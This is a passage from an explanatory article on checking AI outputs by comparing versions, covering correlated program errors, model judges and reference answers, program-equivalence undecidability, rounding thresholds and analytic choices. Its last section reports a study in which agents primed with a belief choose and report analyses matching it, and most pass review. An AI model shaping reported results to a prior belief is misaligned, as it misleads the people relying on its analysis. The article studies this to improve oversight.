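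Reliability here is the share of problems on which a single program, or a group's majority, passes every test. It rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so voting achieved less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed.

| Groups of three | Effectiveness, all the same | Effectiveness, mixed |
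|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, but even the most reliable pair of models (0.97) did slightly worse than the best single model (0.98). Part of the shortfall may come from hard inputs rather than shared reasoning, because the calculation assumes all of a problem's tests are equally difficult. The programs are wrong together either way, so the effect is the same for anyone relying on their agreement.

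Programs that fail on different inputs can also fail for the same reason. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. If two such programs disagree on an input, at least one is wrong there, but their agreement on other inputs is weak evidence that either is right.

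A second model can catch some of the errors that the first misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had models review them. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

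Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant each answer 100 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and both give the same wrong answer to 60 of them. Even a perfect judge would flag only the 80 questions on which one version is right and the other is wrong. The other 920 pairs of answers match, including the 60 in which both are wrong.

If both versions read the same outdated policy page, using a different model for one of them wouldn't help. The shop needs an independent source, so someone should check a random sample of matching pairs against the current policy. With 60 wrong pairs among 920, a sample of 50 has about a 97% chance of including at least one.

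### Judges that cannot work out the answer

Some differences are easy to see, but a judge has to do a calculation to tell whether they matter. Suppose one answer says that a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 10%, and a second answer says that it takes the 10% off first. A £50 item costs £36 either way. If the discounts are 20% and £5, the order matters, because the item costs £35 when the 20% comes off first and £36 when the £5 does. Current models can easily do this arithmetic, but a judge faces the same difficulty whenever the outputs concern tax, medicine or code that it doesn't fully understand.

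*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's own ability matters. Financial analysts marked 1,200 answers from six models to questions in maths, reasoning and finance. Judges then chose the more correct answer from pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts (kappa), separately for questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and incorrectly.

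| Reference given to the judge | GPT-4o had answered correctly | GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A person's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o was poor at judging answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, unless it had a correct reference. Its own answers made good references only when they were right. Its overall kappa with its own answers as references was 0.64, which hides this difference because it had answered most of the questions correctly.

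In a further test, reference answers written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human ones if people had confirmed that they were correct. Unchecked references were risky because models often made mistakes. Of 40 model-written references in MT-Bench, a widely used set for testing chatbots, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

Krumdick and colleagues also report that a small judge given human-written reference answers can outperform a large judge using reference answers it wrote itself. Their figures support this when the judges graded one answer at a time, with Qwen 2.5 7B reaching a kappa of 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.52. When the judges compared two answers, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

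GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions of this kind, so these figures don't show how accurate current judges are. The pattern could still hold for questions a current judge gets wrong. The shop can find out by having its judge answer a set of test questions before judging answers to them, then reporting its judging error rates separately for the questions it got right and those it got wrong.

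Im's results suggest that the form of the reference matters too. The human references in *No Free Labels* stated the answer, whereas the airline policy gave GPT-5.6 Sol only rules to apply to each case. The model marked most of the correct conversations as failures. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the shop could reduce the risk by having a program work out the deadline for each order and telling the judge "The last day to return this order is 10 April", instead of giving it the whole policy and two dates.

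### What undecidability rules out

When the outputs are programs, evaluators can test them or prove properties of them without relying on a language-model judge. However, program equivalence is undecidable, which means no procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same on every input.

The proof builds on a result of Alan Turing's from 1936, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it eventually stops. Suppose that a perfect equivalence checker existed. To find out whether some program P stops, one could write two more programs:

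1. Program A prints 0.
2. Program B runs P and, if P stops, discards P's output and prints 0.

For any program P, it is possible to write two other programs that behave the same exactly when P stops. A checker that could always determine whether two programs are equivalent would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pair of programs, but many particular pairs can still be settled. A single input on which two programs give different results proves that they differ. If there are finitely many inputs and both programs stop on all of them, running both on every input can prove that they always give the same results. For orders placed on any day of one year and delivered within 30 days, comparing the shop's two return rules means checking only 365 × 31 = 11,315 combinations of dates,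 which takes a computer less than a second.

A short proof also works for these two rules, since their deadlines match only if the order arrives on the day of purchase.

A careful tool for comparing programs can answer "same" only when it has a proof, "different" only when it has an example of a difference, and "unknown" otherwise. The theorem implies that such a tool must sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever, but it doesn't determine how often this will happen with the programs a company uses. The company can escalate the cases marked "unknown".

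Undecidability also gives no reason to distrust judges on ordinary prose. It concerns whether two programs always produce the same output. Whether "usually" changes a promise is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on the shop's criterion and on how customers read the sentence.

### Correct programs that diverge near a threshold

Two programs can follow the same specification correctly and still give opposite answers. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed that no one can guarantee consistent results from separately written versions of a program that makes decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision.

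Suppose the shop offers free returns on orders of at least £60, and a customer buys six items at £11.11 each with 10% off. One program discounts each item to £9.999, rounds it to £10.00 and gets a total of £60.00, so returns are free. Another discounts the whole order to £59.994 and rounds it to £59.99, which is a penny too little for free returns. Both programs are correct if the policy doesn't say when to round.

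Accepting totals up to a penny below £60 would fix the problem for this order, but it would also move the threshold to £59.99, where other orders could fall on either side depending on how a program rounds.

In an earlier experiment, small differences in precision had made correct programs look faulty, so Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers. The coding agents received one too, but it didn't prevent every such case. Some conditions in the missile specification concern the angle between three points, and a program can measure that angle on either side. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function allowed a tolerance proportional to the size of the numbers, so they could give different results in practice.

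Suppose a condition holds if the inside angle is below 170°, or equivalently if the outside angle is above 190°, and the function treats values within 1% of the threshold as equal to it. The real tolerance is much smaller. An inside angle of 168.2° is 1.8° below 170°, a difference of more than 1%, so the condition holds. The corresponding outside angle of 191.8° is 1.8° above 190°, a difference of less than 1%, so the condition fails.

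Ron and colleagues counted a program as a failure whenever it disagreed with their reference program, although they acknowledge that the specification was ambiguous. A few of these failures were therefore defensible answers.

The shop can reduce these cases by stating in its policy when to round and by having both versions use the same code for the comparison. It should also record the totals alongside the verdicts, because a reviewer who sees £60.00 and £59.99 can tell that the rounding rule is missing, whereas "free" and "not free" alone look like an ordinary error.

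### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Data analysis involves many more choices than rounding. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs. One of the four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The others concerned coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each prompt stated a belief in a short paragraph and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

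Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions and often reached opposite conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the data were shuffled so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40, with three people assessing each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. Passing meant only that the reviewer saw no error serious enough to make the result untrustworthy. Reviewers worked from a structured summary of each analysis and agreed only weakly with one another (0.30 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa). The test therefore shows that opposing analyses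 can pass a normal review, but not that they are equally good.

A judge would have no trouble seeing that two of these reports disagree, but neither report reveals which other analyses its agent tried and rejected. Miao and colleagues propose running many agents with different beliefs, keeping every analysis that passes review, and calculating where a reported result falls among them. They call this the m-value:

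m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share of results at or above it)

For immigration, Miao and colleagues kept 4,392 analyses. If 66 of them had results at or below the reported one, its m-value would be 2 × 66 / 4,392, or 0.03. A low m-value means that few acceptable analyses give such an extreme result. Of the human researchers' analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the researchers had picked acceptable analyses at random.

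A low m-value doesn't prove that an analysis is wrong, because an unusual choice can be the best one. The value also depends on which analyses the agents happen to try, though a second set of agents using another company's model agreed on 93% of the cases below 0.05. Running all the analyses for the immigration question cost about $100.

The full set also shows which choices cause the disagreement. Of the 4,392 analyses, 71% found that immigration lowered support for welfare. Those that counted all immigrants living in a country were much more likely to find a negative effect, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find a positive one. A reviewer who receives two opposing reports can then consider which measure suits the question, even though neither report would have shown that the choice of measure was decisive.
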